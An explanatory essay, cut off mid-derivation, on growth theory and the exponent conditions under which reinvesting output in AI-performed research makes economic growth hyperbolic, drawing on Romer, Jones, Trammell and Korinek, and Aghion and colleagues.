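# When Reinvesting Output in AI Researchers Makes Growth Hyperbolic

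## Why does growth theory treat researchers differently from machines?

Growth theory is the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. In the United States, output per person has risen by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Much of that rise comes from technology, meaning better instructions for turning the same raw materials into more valuable things. Since about 1990, economists have modelled technology as the product of deliberate research, in which people produce ideas that raise output.

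Output can pay for more machines, but it does not add to the number of people, and in the standard models people do the research. Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers rises. If machines could do the research, output could buy more of it, and under some conditions growth in the models would become hyperbolic, meaning that output would reach infinity at a finite date. Whether those conditions hold depends on a few exponents, most of which already appear in the models with human researchers.

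### Everyone can use an idea at once

Most goods are rival, which means that one person's use of a hammer, for example, keeps everybody else from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the observation that ideas are not rival, since any number of factories can follow the same design at the same time. Jones (2019) gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a solution of minerals, salts and a little sugar in water that saves children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Any number of parents can use the recipe at once, although the sugar could run short if more of them needed it.

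Skills are intangible, like ideas, but they are rival. Romer's example is the ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. Copying a design, by contrast, costs almost nothing compared with creating it. In this sense a researcher is a scarce input, like a lathe, but the designs a researcher produces are not scarce once they exist.

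Non-rivalry leads to increasing returns to scale, meaning that if all inputs double, output more than doubles. A firm can double a factory's output by building an identical factory on identical land and hiring the same number of workers again, without having to invent the product again. So doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output, and any improvement in the ideas raises output further.

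Romer illustrates this with a maker of disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper prints "trillion" megabytes, apparently meaning trillion bytes.) A second factory with another 100 workers brings the total to 4 million. If the firm had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would have raised output to 6 million megabytes, three times the original amount.

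For a whole economy, the usual way to write this is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and A is the stock of knowledge, measured by how much it multiplies output from given inputs. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Because the exponents on K and L sum to one, doubling both doubles output. Doubling A as well quadruples it.

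Output per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. A million office workers need a million computers but only one spreadsheet program. So a larger population that finds more ideas can make each of its members richer, which sharing out machines could not do.

### How research turns into knowledge

The idea production function is the equation that gives the growth of knowledge from research input and the existing stock of knowledge. In the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses, it is

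g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

Here g_A is the growth rate of knowledge, (dA/dt)/A. R is research input, for now simply the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The argument depends on the two exponents.

λ is the percentage by which the flow of new ideas rises when research input rises by 1%. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a drug against the same disease and ten more join them. Some of the newcomers will test compounds that the others are already testing. If λ is 0.5, the doubling raises the flow of ideas by 41%; if λ is 1, nobody duplicates anybody's work and the flow doubles. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

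β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find: the percentage by which the growth rate of knowledge falls, at constant research input, when the stock of knowledge is 1% higher. Computer chips are the standard illustration. The number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, a steady 35% a year. But by the end of that period, Jones reports, each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Effort went up and the growth rate did not, so the advance of the technology itself must have been making further advances harder. With β = 1, each doubling of knowledge halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve. With β = 3 it cuts that rate to an eighth.

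Multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives the absolute amount of new knowledge per year, dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β). If β is between 0 and 1, a larger stock of knowledge helps researchers add more each year, but less than proportionally. If β is above 1, a larger stock reduces the amount they add. In both cases, ideas get harder to find in the sense that the same research effort produces a lower growth rate as knowledge accumulates.

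### Growth of knowledge follows growth in the number of researchers

Romer's own equation had β = 0 and λ = 1. A fixed number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and defended the choice by arguing that recent history gave no evidence of diminishing opportunities for research.

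Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of the industrialised countries contradicts Romer's model. The number of researchers has grown a great deal, so under Romer's equation growth should have sped up greatly, but it has held steady or slowed. Jones therefore modified the model, which in the notation used here amounts to making β positive.

What follows from a positive β takes only a few lines. Take logarithms of the idea production function:

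log g_A = log θ + λ log R − β log A

Differentiate with respect to time. The derivative of a logarithm is a growth rate, so

growth rate of g_A = λ g_R − β g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Knowledge grows steadily when the left side is zero, which requires

g_A = (λ/β) g_R

Knowledge growth moves towards this rate on its own. If knowledge is growing faster than this, the right side of the previous line is negative and growth slows, and if it is growing more slowly, growth speeds up. The ratio λ/β, written r, measures the returns to research. If r were 0.5 and the number of researchers rose by 2% a year, knowledge growth would settle at 1% a year.

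If the number of researchers stays constant (g_R = 0), the growth rate of knowledge falls towards zero. From an initial rate of g₀, it is g₀/(1 + β g₀ t) after t years. With β = 1 and an initial rate of 2%, knowledge grows by 1% a year after 50 years and by 0.5% after 150. In this example, the researchers still add the same absolute amount each year, and knowledge has doubled by year 50, but that amount is a shrinking fraction of the growing stock. Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside.

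On the steady path, the idea production function makes knowledge, A, proportional to R^(λ/β), so knowledge keeps growing only if the number of researchers, R, keeps growing. A one-off 1% increase in researchers eventually raises knowledge by r%, where r = λ/β, and growth then returns to its old rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model that also has capital and research spending. Saving more, or moving more resources into research, changes the level of output and the path towards it, but the long-run growth rate still depends on population and the exponents.

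Growth can take a long time to return to its long-run rate. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2% gets halfway back to a long-run rate of 1% in 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2.

This slowness is also how Jones reconciles the theory with the historical record, which at first seems to count against it. Of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in US output per person since the 1950s, Jones attributes only 0.3 to population growth, 0.7 to a rising share of people in research, 0.5 to more schooling, 0.3 to better allocation of talent and other resources, and 0.2 to a larger fraction of people in work. Jones describes parts of this accounting as back-of-the-envelope, and the split between population and research share depends on an assumed value for the returns to scale. The argument depends only on the other contributions having ceilings, and they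 do. For example, the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%, and years of schooling cannot exceed a lifetime.

Schooling is only a limited substitute for more researchers, because it doesn't make each generation better than the last. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, then 20 years of it raise every generation's productivity above that of untrained researchers by the same multiple. For quality to grow exponentially, a child whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour of class. Jones sees essentially no evidence that this happens.

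### What output can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can increase its stock. Machines meet the definition. The standard equation for capital is

dK/dt = sY − δK

where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Output appears on the right-hand side, so a richer economy builds more machines.

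The corresponding equation for people is dL/dt = nL, which does not include output and takes the population growth rate n as given. Jones defends this form on biological grounds, because people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. Income could still matter by changing n, but in modern economies higher income does not raise the population. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, an annotated list of publications, Jones points out that fertility in high-income countries is already below replacement, with women having fewer than two children on average.

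A company can hire more researchers, but it hires them away from other work, and the economy as a whole can do this only until everyone is a researcher. Spending on research can change who does it and how well they are equipped, but it doesn't increase the number of people in the economy.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) centre their account of present-day growth on an asymmetry between capital and labour. Capital accumulates along with output and labour does not, and the scarcer of the two limits what the economy can produce. Adding machines alone cannot overcome this limit, because with A and L fixed and α below one, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, until all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. To keep growing, the economy needs new ideas and therefore researchers, whose number ultimately grows only as fast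 as the population.

### Three kinds of growth, and the time to infinity

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, such as 2% a year. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, for example from 2% to 4% over 35 years and to 8% over the next 35. The quantity eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity, and in the model the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date.

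A single equation shows how finite time can be enough. Let knowledge start at A = 1 and follow

dA/dt = 0.02 A^(1+ε)

with time in years. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of 0.02 A^ε, which is 2% at the start whatever ε is. What ε determines is how the growth rate responds as A rises. To solve the equation for ε ≠ 0, collect the A terms on one side and integrate:

(1 − A^(−ε))/ε = 0.02 t, so A(t) = (1 − 0.02 ε t)^(−1/ε)

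If ε is positive, the bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(0.02 ε), and A goes to infinity at that time. That is 50 years for ε = 1, 100 years for ε = 0.5 and 500 years for ε = 0.1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. With a coefficient c in place of 0.02 and a starting level A₀, the date is 1/(ε c A₀^ε).

When ε = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years. By then the growth rate has doubled too, so the second takes 12.5 years, the third 6.25, and so on. These times sum to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. For other positive values of ε, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, and the sum is still finite.

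At ε = 0 the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.02 A, so A grows exponentially and doubles every 35 years. When ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last, and A grows only as a power of time. For ε = −0.5 it is (1 + 0.01 t)², and for ε = −1 it is the straight line 1 + 0.02 t. A constant number of human researchers gives this slower growth, with ε = −β.

| ε | A after 25 years | A after 49 years | A after 99 years | Reaches infinity |
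|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 50 | – | after 50 years |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 10,000 | after 100 years |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 9.1 | after 500 years |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | never |
| −0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.0 | never |
| −1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | never |

Although only one of them ends in infinity, the rows for 0.1 and 0 differ so little for most of a century that an observer with noisy data would struggle to tell them apart.

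Double-exponential growth is missing from the table because no value of ε produces it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats this as a weakness of the power-law form. For a general equation dA/dt = f(A), the time from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards, so growth has a finite end date only if that integral is finite. The integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.001 but infinite for f(A) = A log A, whose solution is double-exponential. A narrow band of growth therefore lies between the exponential and the hyperbolic, and a modeller who assumes that f(A) is a power of A excludes it before looking at any data. Rising growth rates also don't prove that growth is hyperbolic. A quantity whose monthly growth rate goes from 10% to 20% to 30%, and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which eventually outgrows every exponential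 but never reaches infinity in finite time.

A hyperbola can describe a large rise before it fails, so using one doesn't require believing in the infinity itself. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. About a month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the world population was still finite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and reads such a date as a time before which something left out of the model must take over.

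### Symbols in the main papers

β is the most confusing symbol because its meaning varies between papers. Trammell and Korinek use it for the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Jones does the same in the 2021 review but writes this quantity as 1 − φ in other papers. Erdil and Besiroglu call that rate φ and use β for capital's exponent in production. The table also includes ξ, which matters once machines can do research. It is the percentage by which the flow of ideas rises when capital used in research rises by 1%.

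| Quantity | Symbol | Jones | Trammell and Korinek | Erdil and Besiroglu | Ord | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research elasticity | λ | λ | λ | λ | λ | λ |
| Rate at which ideas get harder to find | β | β or 1 − φ | β | φ | β | β |
| Returns to research | r = λ/β | λ/β | λ/β | λ/φ | λ/β | r |
| Capital exponent in production | α | α | α | β | – | – |
| Capital exponent in research | ξ | – | ξ | λ | – | – |
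| Growth exponent ε when research input is proportional to A | λ − β | – | λ − β | – | r − 1 | ε |

Ord's r is easy to confuse with the returns to research, r = λ/β. Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt. Both exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one can be used to tell whether growth is hyperbolic in that model, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for instance, Ord's r is 1.3 and the returns to research are 2.

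## What happens when output can buy research?

In the simplest case where output can buy more research, machines can do everything researchers do, while people still make all the goods, including the machines. Trammell and Korinek analyse this case by replacing the number of researchers, R, in the idea production function g_A = θ R^λ A^(−β) with a quantity that grows in proportion to output.

### From output to machines to ideas

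Start with the production of goods. Trammell and Korinek assume that capital and labour are gross complements there, which means that the scarcer one limits output. A driver with two lorries delivers little more than a driver with one. Labour ends up as the scarce input, so output depends on the number of workers and on how productive technology makes each of them:

Y ∝ A L

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the production function Y = A K^α L^(1−α) with α set to zero.

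Dividing the capital equation, dK/dt = sY − δK, by K gives capital's growth rate, sY/K − δ. When output grows at a steady rate g, capital eventually grows at the same rate, so K/Y settles at s/(g + δ). If people invest 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and output grows by 2% a year, capital is worth about 3.6 years of output. Capital grows faster than output when the ratio is below this level and more slowly when it is above, so the ratio returns to 3.6. As long as the ratio is constant, K ∝ Y ∝ A L.

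Finally, machines take the place of researchers. If a constant fraction of capital does research, then R is proportional to K, and

g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^λ ∝ A^(−β) (A L)^λ = A^(λ−β) L^λ

People still appear in the equation, as L, but they now contribute by building the machines.

### The condition λ > β

With a constant population, this is the equation dA/dt ∝ A^(1+ε) with ε = λ − β. For a constant number of human researchers, ε was −β. Reinvestment therefore adds λ to the exponent, and the outcome depends on whether that is enough to make it positive:

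- If λ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic.
- If λ equals β, growth is exponential. (This requires a constant population. If the number of workers rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, and growth is double-exponential.)
- If λ is less than β, growth fades, though more slowly than it would with a fixed team of people. With λ = 1, β = 3 and an initial rate of 2%, knowledge still grows by 0.67% a year after 50 years, against 0.5% with human researchers.

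Suppose knowledge doubles. Each worker then produces twice as much, so the economy has twice as many machines and twice the research input, which multiplies the growth rate of knowledge by 2^λ. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ = 1, the growth rate ends up 1.41 times its previous level if β = 0.5, and a quarter of that level if β = 3. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls the first effect an economic feedback loop and likewise sets it against diminishing returns to ideas.

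The returns to research are r = λ/β, so the condition λ > β is the same as r > 1. But r alone does not determine how soon the explosion comes. For example, r is 2 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.5 and when λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Starting from 2% growth, the first pair leads to infinity after 100 years and the second after 1,000. This matters in practice because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, the best-known estimates identify the ratio without showing whether both exponents are high or both are low.

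The derivation requires only that the scarce research input grow in proportion to output, so the input need not be a machine. Trammell and Korinek consider the possibility that automated researchers run short of information that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job. A million virtual scientists might then be of little use without a larger economy to learn from. But if this information grows in proportion to output, the equation is the same as before.

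### Capital falls behind, but growth still explodes

The ratio of capital to output, s/(g + δ), falls when growth speeds up. With the numbers above, it is 3.6 at 2% growth but only 1 at 20%. Capital therefore lags behind output in an explosion, and the simple formula, which treats the two as proportional, overstates research input.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that the explosion survives this. They take λ = 1 and follow capital separately. Leaving out depreciation and setting the constants to one, the two growth rates are

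g_A = K A^(−β) and g_K = A/K

Multiplying them makes K disappear:

g_A g_K = A^(1−β)

Now suppose that β is below one and that knowledge and capital grew at the same rate. A/K would then be constant, and so would g_K. But g_A can also be written as (K/A) A^(1−β), which would be rising, so the two rates could not stay equal. Aghion and colleagues conclude that knowledge must grow faster than capital. Replacing g_K by the larger g_A in the product gives g_A² > A^(1−β), or

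g_A > A^((1−β)/2)

The exponent is positive, so knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date.

The lag does delay that date. On the path that the economy approaches, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to knowledge raised to the power (1−β)/2, half the exponent in the simple formula. With β = 0.5 and knowledge growing by 2% at the start of that path, knowledge becomes infinite after 200 years instead of 100. For other values of λ, the same steps give an exponent of (λ − β)/(1 + λ), which is positive exactly when λ exceeds β, so the condition for hyperbolic growth is unchanged.

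### Growth when the loop is too weak

If λ is less than β, lasting growth still needs a growing population, but each percentage point of population growth now produces more of it. Let the population grow at rate n. Capital grows in line with output, at g_A + n, so for the growth rate of knowledge to be steady,

λ (g_A + n) − β g_A = 0, which gives g_A = n λ/(β − λ)

With human researchers, long-run knowledge growth was n λ/β, where n is population growth. When λ/β is one third, automating research raises long-run knowledge growth from one third of population growth to one half.

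The increase comes from repeated rounds of reinvestment. A 1% rise in research input eventually raises knowledge by r%. Output is then r% higher and buys r% more research, which raises knowledge by another r²%, and so on. For r = 1/3, the rounds add up to 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. In general, the sum is r/(1 − r), which equals λ/(β − λ). If r is one or more, the rounds do not shrink, so the sum is infinite.

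| Returns to research r | Knowledge growth per 1% of population growth, human researchers | The same, automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |

Trammell and Korinek use an economy-wide estimate of r of about one third. At that value, automating research alone makes only a modest difference to long-run growth. At higher values, long-run growth becomes very sensitive to r, and raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the growth rate.

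A weak loop also cannot sustain growth if the population is shrinking. Jones shows that if the number of human researchers falls at a constant rate, knowledge levels off at a finite value. With λ = 1, β = 3, initial growth of 2% and a population that shrinks by 1% a year, knowledge never exceeds 1.9 times its starting level. The same calculation with the automated equation raises that limit to only 2.2 times. Even with λ above β, growth can stall if the workforce that builds the machines shrinks fast enough.

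### A temporary surge

The long-run rate is a poor guide to the first decades after automation, when research input could rise very quickly. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with computer chips, starting from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable as the brain and needed no more computation, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips had been doubling about every ten months for six years. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64.

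Information processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US output, so spending on it could also rise many times over before the economy ran short of people to build the chips. Eventually it would run short, and growth would then fall towards the long-run rate.

With λ = 1, β = 3 and a constant population, a tenfold jump in research input when knowledge is growing by 1% a year raises that growth rate to 10%. If the added researchers are people and their number then stays fixed, growth falls back to 1% after 30 years, by which time knowledge has risen 2.2-fold. If they are machines and their number keeps rising in proportion to output, growth takes 45 years to fall back to 1%, and knowledge rises 3.2-fold. The machine case again assumes that capital keeps pace with output, which somewhat overstates the machines' contribution. The surge ends in both cases because β is larger than λ.

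Jones considers how the number of human researchers could surge without automation. Fewer than 10 million people, one or two in every thousand, work in research, and many with the talent for it never get the education or the opportunity. As China, India and other countries develop, the number of researchers could rise threefold or even sevenfold. With r = 1/3, this would eventually make income per person 1.44 or 1.91 times what it would otherwise have been. If half of the effect arrived within a century, it would add roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, a large but temporary gain.

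A one-off increase in researchers, however large, raises only the constant in front of A^(−β), whereas reinvestment changes the exponent from −β to λ − β. Once research is automated, the effect of a further one-off increase, such as moving more machines into research, depends on the new exponent. In an earlier and longer version of their guide, Trammell and Korinek show that such an increase leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged when λ is below β and raises it permanently when the two are equal. When λ is larger, the economy is already heading for infinity, and the increase makes it get there sooner.

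A surge that would otherwise fade might still have permanent effects. Trammell and Korinek argue that machines could, in principle, do all the work of making goods, and that faster research would bring such machines sooner. If they arrived before the surge ended, capital could produce goods without human labor, and the loop would become stronger.

### Lab equipment models

Since at least the 1990s, economists have written models in which output buys research. In a "lab equipment" model, the input to research is the economy's own output, in the form of instruments, materials and buildings, and the number of scientists is not a separate input. Trammell and Korinek consider this assumption unrealistic, though economists have found it convenient. They trace a prominent line of these models to a 1998 textbook by Aghion and Howitt.

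If research spending is a constant share of output and Y = A L, a lab equipment model gives the same equation as automated research, g_A ∝ A^(λ−β) L^λ. Yet lab equipment models usually produce steady growth. One way they can do this is by setting λ equal to β and holding the population constant, but then growth is steady because of the choice of exponents.

Many lab equipment models avoid an explosion in a different way, because firms choose not to do the research that would cause it. An innovator profits only until someone else comes up with something better, so if innovations arrived ever faster, nobody could recover the cost of making them. Automating research makes it cheaper to expand but doesn't remove this limit.

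Trammell's *Second Wave Endogenous Growth Models and Automation* describes another school of models, in which a growing population develops more kinds of goods, so that the research effort on each good stays the same. Each good then improves at a constant rate even though total research effort keeps rising. If these models are right, constant growth alongside a rising number of researchers is not evidence that ideas get harder to find, and the β inferred from that history may be too high.

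Trammell found an awkward implication in almost all models of this school. If spreading research over more products slows growth, then concentrating it on fewer should speed growth up. Taken literally, the models imply that shrinking the range of products quickly enough would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time, even without automation. Any country could have tried a milder version of this, and Trammell finds it implausible that such an opportunity has been available all along.

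One model avoids the problem by assuming that adding researchers soon does almost nothing to speed up the improvement of any single product. In an extreme version, the growth rate has a ceiling however much research is done at once, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. Trammell thinks this is not so crazy, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Automating research would then bring growth up to the ceiling but no further, unless better technology also raised the ceiling.

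Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher. If so, the equation with λ − β in the exponent is a reasonable place to start, but estimating β as if harder ideas explained the whole decline will make the loop look weaker than it is.

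## How do the returns to capital enter the inequality?

The condition λ > β applies when machines do the research and people make the goods. Extra machines in the factories then add nothing to output, because workers are the bottleneck. If machines can do some of the production work too, α rises above zero, and an extra machine adds to the output available for building more machines in two ways. In a factory it raises output immediately, and in a laboratory it adds to knowledge, which raises output later. The two effects add up, so growth can become hyperbolic even when neither would be strong enough alone.

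The economy now has these two equations:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^ξ

The exponent ξ equals λ if machines do all the research and is lower if people still do some of it. For simplicity, the population and the number of human researchers stay constant, a fixed fraction of capital does research, and people invest a fixed share s of output.

Suppose this economy had 1% more capital at every date than it otherwise would, in factories and laboratories alike. The factories would produce α% more. The laboratories would find ideas faster, and knowledge would end up ξ/β% above the level it would otherwise have reached, for the same reason that 1% more researchers raise it by λ/β%. Output would therefore end up α + ξ/β percent higher. But keeping 1% more capital in place takes only 1% more investment, and so only 1% more output. If the machines yield more than that, the surplus buys further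 machines, which yield a surplus of their own. Growth is hyperbolic if

α + ξ/β > 1

This combined-returns inequality reduces to the earlier condition λ/β > 1 when α = 0 and ξ = λ. If machines do all the research and the returns to research are one third, growth becomes hyperbolic once α exceeds two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu do the same calculation with returns of 0.32 and get a threshold of 0.68.

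### Setting capital proportional to output

Trammell and Korinek derive the condition in a few lines by assuming, as before, that capital stays proportional to output. With L constant, K ∝ Y means

K ∝ A K^α, so K^(1−α) ∝ A and K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

The exponent 1/(1−α) is a multiplier. If α = 1/3 and technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%, and in time so does capital. The extra capital raises output by another third of a percent, which in turn raises capital by another third of a percent, and so on. These increases add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5, so capital ends up 1.5% higher. With α = 0.9, it ends up 10% higher.

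Putting this into the equation for knowledge gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is positive, which means ξ/(1−α) > β. Multiplying both sides by (1−α)/β and adding α turns this into α + ξ/β > 1.

If ξ = 1 and β = 2, the loop through research is too weak to sustain growth by itself. With α = 0, the exponent on A is −1 and growth fades. With α = 0.5, the exponent is 0 and growth is exponential. With α = 0.6, the exponent is 0.5 and growth is hyperbolic.

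If the inequality fails, lasting exponential growth still needs a growing population, but a higher α makes each percentage point of population growth go further. Let the population grow at rate n and let machines do all the research. On a steady path, capital grows at n + g_A/(1−α), so the growth rate of knowledge is constant when

β g_A = λ (n + g_A/(1−α)), which gives g_A = λ n/(β − λ/(1−α))

Growth is steady here, so capital grows in line with output and the formula is exact. The table applies the formula with λ = 1, β = 3 and population growth of 1% a year.

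| α | Growth of knowledge | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1/3 | 0.67% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 7% | 20% |

The threshold in this example is two thirds. An economy just below it never reaches infinite output, but it can still grow at unprecedented rates.

### The short formula gives the wrong date

The short derivation leaves out the lag of capital behind output, so it gives the right threshold but predicts the explosion too early, as it did when only research was automated.

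An example in which all three exponents are one half shows by how much. Leave out depreciation and set the constants to one:

dK/dt = A K^(1/2)

g_A = A^(−1/2) K^(1/2)

The inequality holds because 1/2 + 1 > 1. In the short formula, g_A is proportional to A^(1/2), so knowledge would grow as (T−t)^(−2), where T is the date at which it becomes infinite. We can find the true path by supposing instead that knowledge grows as (T−t)^(−4) and capital as (T−t)^(−6), then checking both equations.

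In the capital equation, the left side is the derivative of (T−t)^(−6), which is 6 (T−t)^(−7). On the right, A contributes a factor of (T−t)^(−4) and K^(1/2) contributes a factor of (T−t)^(−3), so their product is (T−t)^(−7).

In the knowledge equation, the growth rate of (T−t)^(−4) is 4/(T−t). On the right-hand side, A^(−1/2) contributes a factor of (T−t)² and K^(1/2) contributes a factor of (T−t)^(−3), and their product is 1/(T−t).

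The powers match in both equations, and matching the constants gives the exact solution A = 576 (T−t)^(−4) and K = 9216 (T−t)^(−6). Output is A K^(1/2), so it grows as (T−t)^(−7), one power faster than capital. The ratio of capital to output therefore shrinks in proportion to the time remaining, T−t.

| Years before T | Growth of knowledge | Growth of capital | Growth of output | Capital/output (200 years before T = 1) |
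|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 3% | 3.5% | 1 |
| 100 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 8% | 12% | 14% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20% | 30% | 35% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 0.05 |

On this path the growth rate of knowledge is 4/(T−t), which is proportional to A^(1/4). The short formula made it proportional to A^(1/2). Starting from 2% growth, the explosion is 200 years away, but the short formula would put it 100 years away.

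The same matching works for any values of the exponents. It gives a growth rate of knowledge proportional to A raised to the power

(ξ − β(1−α))/(1 − α + ξ)

The short formula's exponent, ξ/(1−α) − β, equals [ξ − β(1−α)]/(1−α), which has the same numerator as the true exponent. The two exponents therefore always have the same sign, so the short formula gives the right threshold. But the true exponent has a larger denominator, so the growth rate responds less to each gain in knowledge than the short formula implies. With α = 0 and ξ = λ, the true exponent becomes (λ − β)/(1 + λ), the same as in the economy where only research is automated.

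Depreciation brings the two paths closer together at first. The capital–output ratio, roughly s/(g + δ), hardly changes while growth is slow compared with depreciation, so capital grows nearly as fast as output in the early decades. If 5% of capital wears out each year and the economy starts on the path it would tend to follow anyway, the numerical solution puts the explosion about 160 years after knowledge growth reaches 2%, compared with 100 years under the short formula and 200 years without depreciation.

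### A wrong proof and two right ones

Matching exponents shows that an explosive path exists, but not that every economy that satisfies the inequality ends up on one. The second claim turned out to be harder to prove than it looked.

The inequality comes from the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, which gives four examples of growth explosions. They call an explosion Type I if growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, as in double-exponential growth, and Type II if output becomes infinite at a finite date.

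In the first example, machines make all the goods and knowledge grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Output is then AK, and without depreciation it grows at g + sA, where g is the growth rate of knowledge. This rate rises exponentially along with A, so the explosion is of Type I. In the second example, machines do only the research, and the explosion is of Type II.

The third example lies in between. Machines do some of the work in factories and some of it in laboratories, people do the rest, and output can still become infinite at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues state the condition as a product, which they call γ. In the notation used here it is

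γ = ξ/((1−α) β) > 1

The fourth example doesn't rely on capital. An AI system improves its own cognitive abilities at a rate that rises more than proportionally with those abilities, so they become infinite at a finite date. Aghion and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that producing output also takes physical work, so in their example output explodes only if the resulting intelligence can speed up innovation in physical tasks too.

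The condition in the third example was correct, but its proof was not. The proof multiplied the growth rates of capital and knowledge, as in the second example, and concluded that g_A, the growth rate of knowledge, must rise at least as fast as A^((γ−1)/2). This is false when α = 0, ξ = 1 and β = 1/2, so that γ = 2. The proof then implies that g_A rises at least as fast as A^(1/2), but it rises only as A^(1/4).

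Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) recalls being pleased that this proof was not trivial, but always suspecting there was a cleaner one. Jones had long considered the problem an excellent test for AI models, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved it on 13 December 2025. Jones wrote "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" when posting the answer on 2 January 2026.

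### The proof by a change of variables

The difficulty is that each quantity appears in the equation for its own change. Capital's growth depends on K^α as well as on A, and the growth of knowledge depends on A as well as on K:

dK/dt = s L^(1−α) A K^α − δK

dA/dt = c K^ξ A^(1−β)

where c is a constant that includes the contribution of human researchers. The ChatGPT proof removes this dependence by measuring capital and knowledge on new scales:

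k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β

The first definition comes from dividing the capital equation by K^α, which leaves K^(−α) dK/dt on the left. This is the derivative of K^(1−α), apart from a constant factor, so K^(1−α) is the natural variable. Dividing the knowledge equation by A^(1−β) leads to A^β in the same way. Mathematicians use this substitution for Bernoulli equations.

On the new scales, and leaving depreciation aside for the moment, the equations are

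dk/dt = c₁ A and da/dt = c₂ K^ξ

with constants c₁ and c₂. Since A = a^(1/β) and K = k^(1/(1−α)), this is the same as

dk/dt = c₁ a^n and da/dt = c₂ k^m, where n = 1/β and m = ξ/(1−α)

Now capital grows at a speed that depends only on knowledge, and knowledge grows at a speed that depends only on capital. The ChatGPT proof continues by differentiating a second time, but it is quicker to divide the first equation by the second, which removes time:

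dk/da = (c₁/c₂) a^n/k^m

Collecting the k terms on one side and integrating gives

k^(m+1)/(m+1) = (c₁/c₂) a^(n+1)/(n+1) + constant

As a grows, the constant on the right stops mattering, whatever levels of capital and knowledge the economy started with. So k becomes proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). Putting this into the equation for a leaves a single equation in a single variable:

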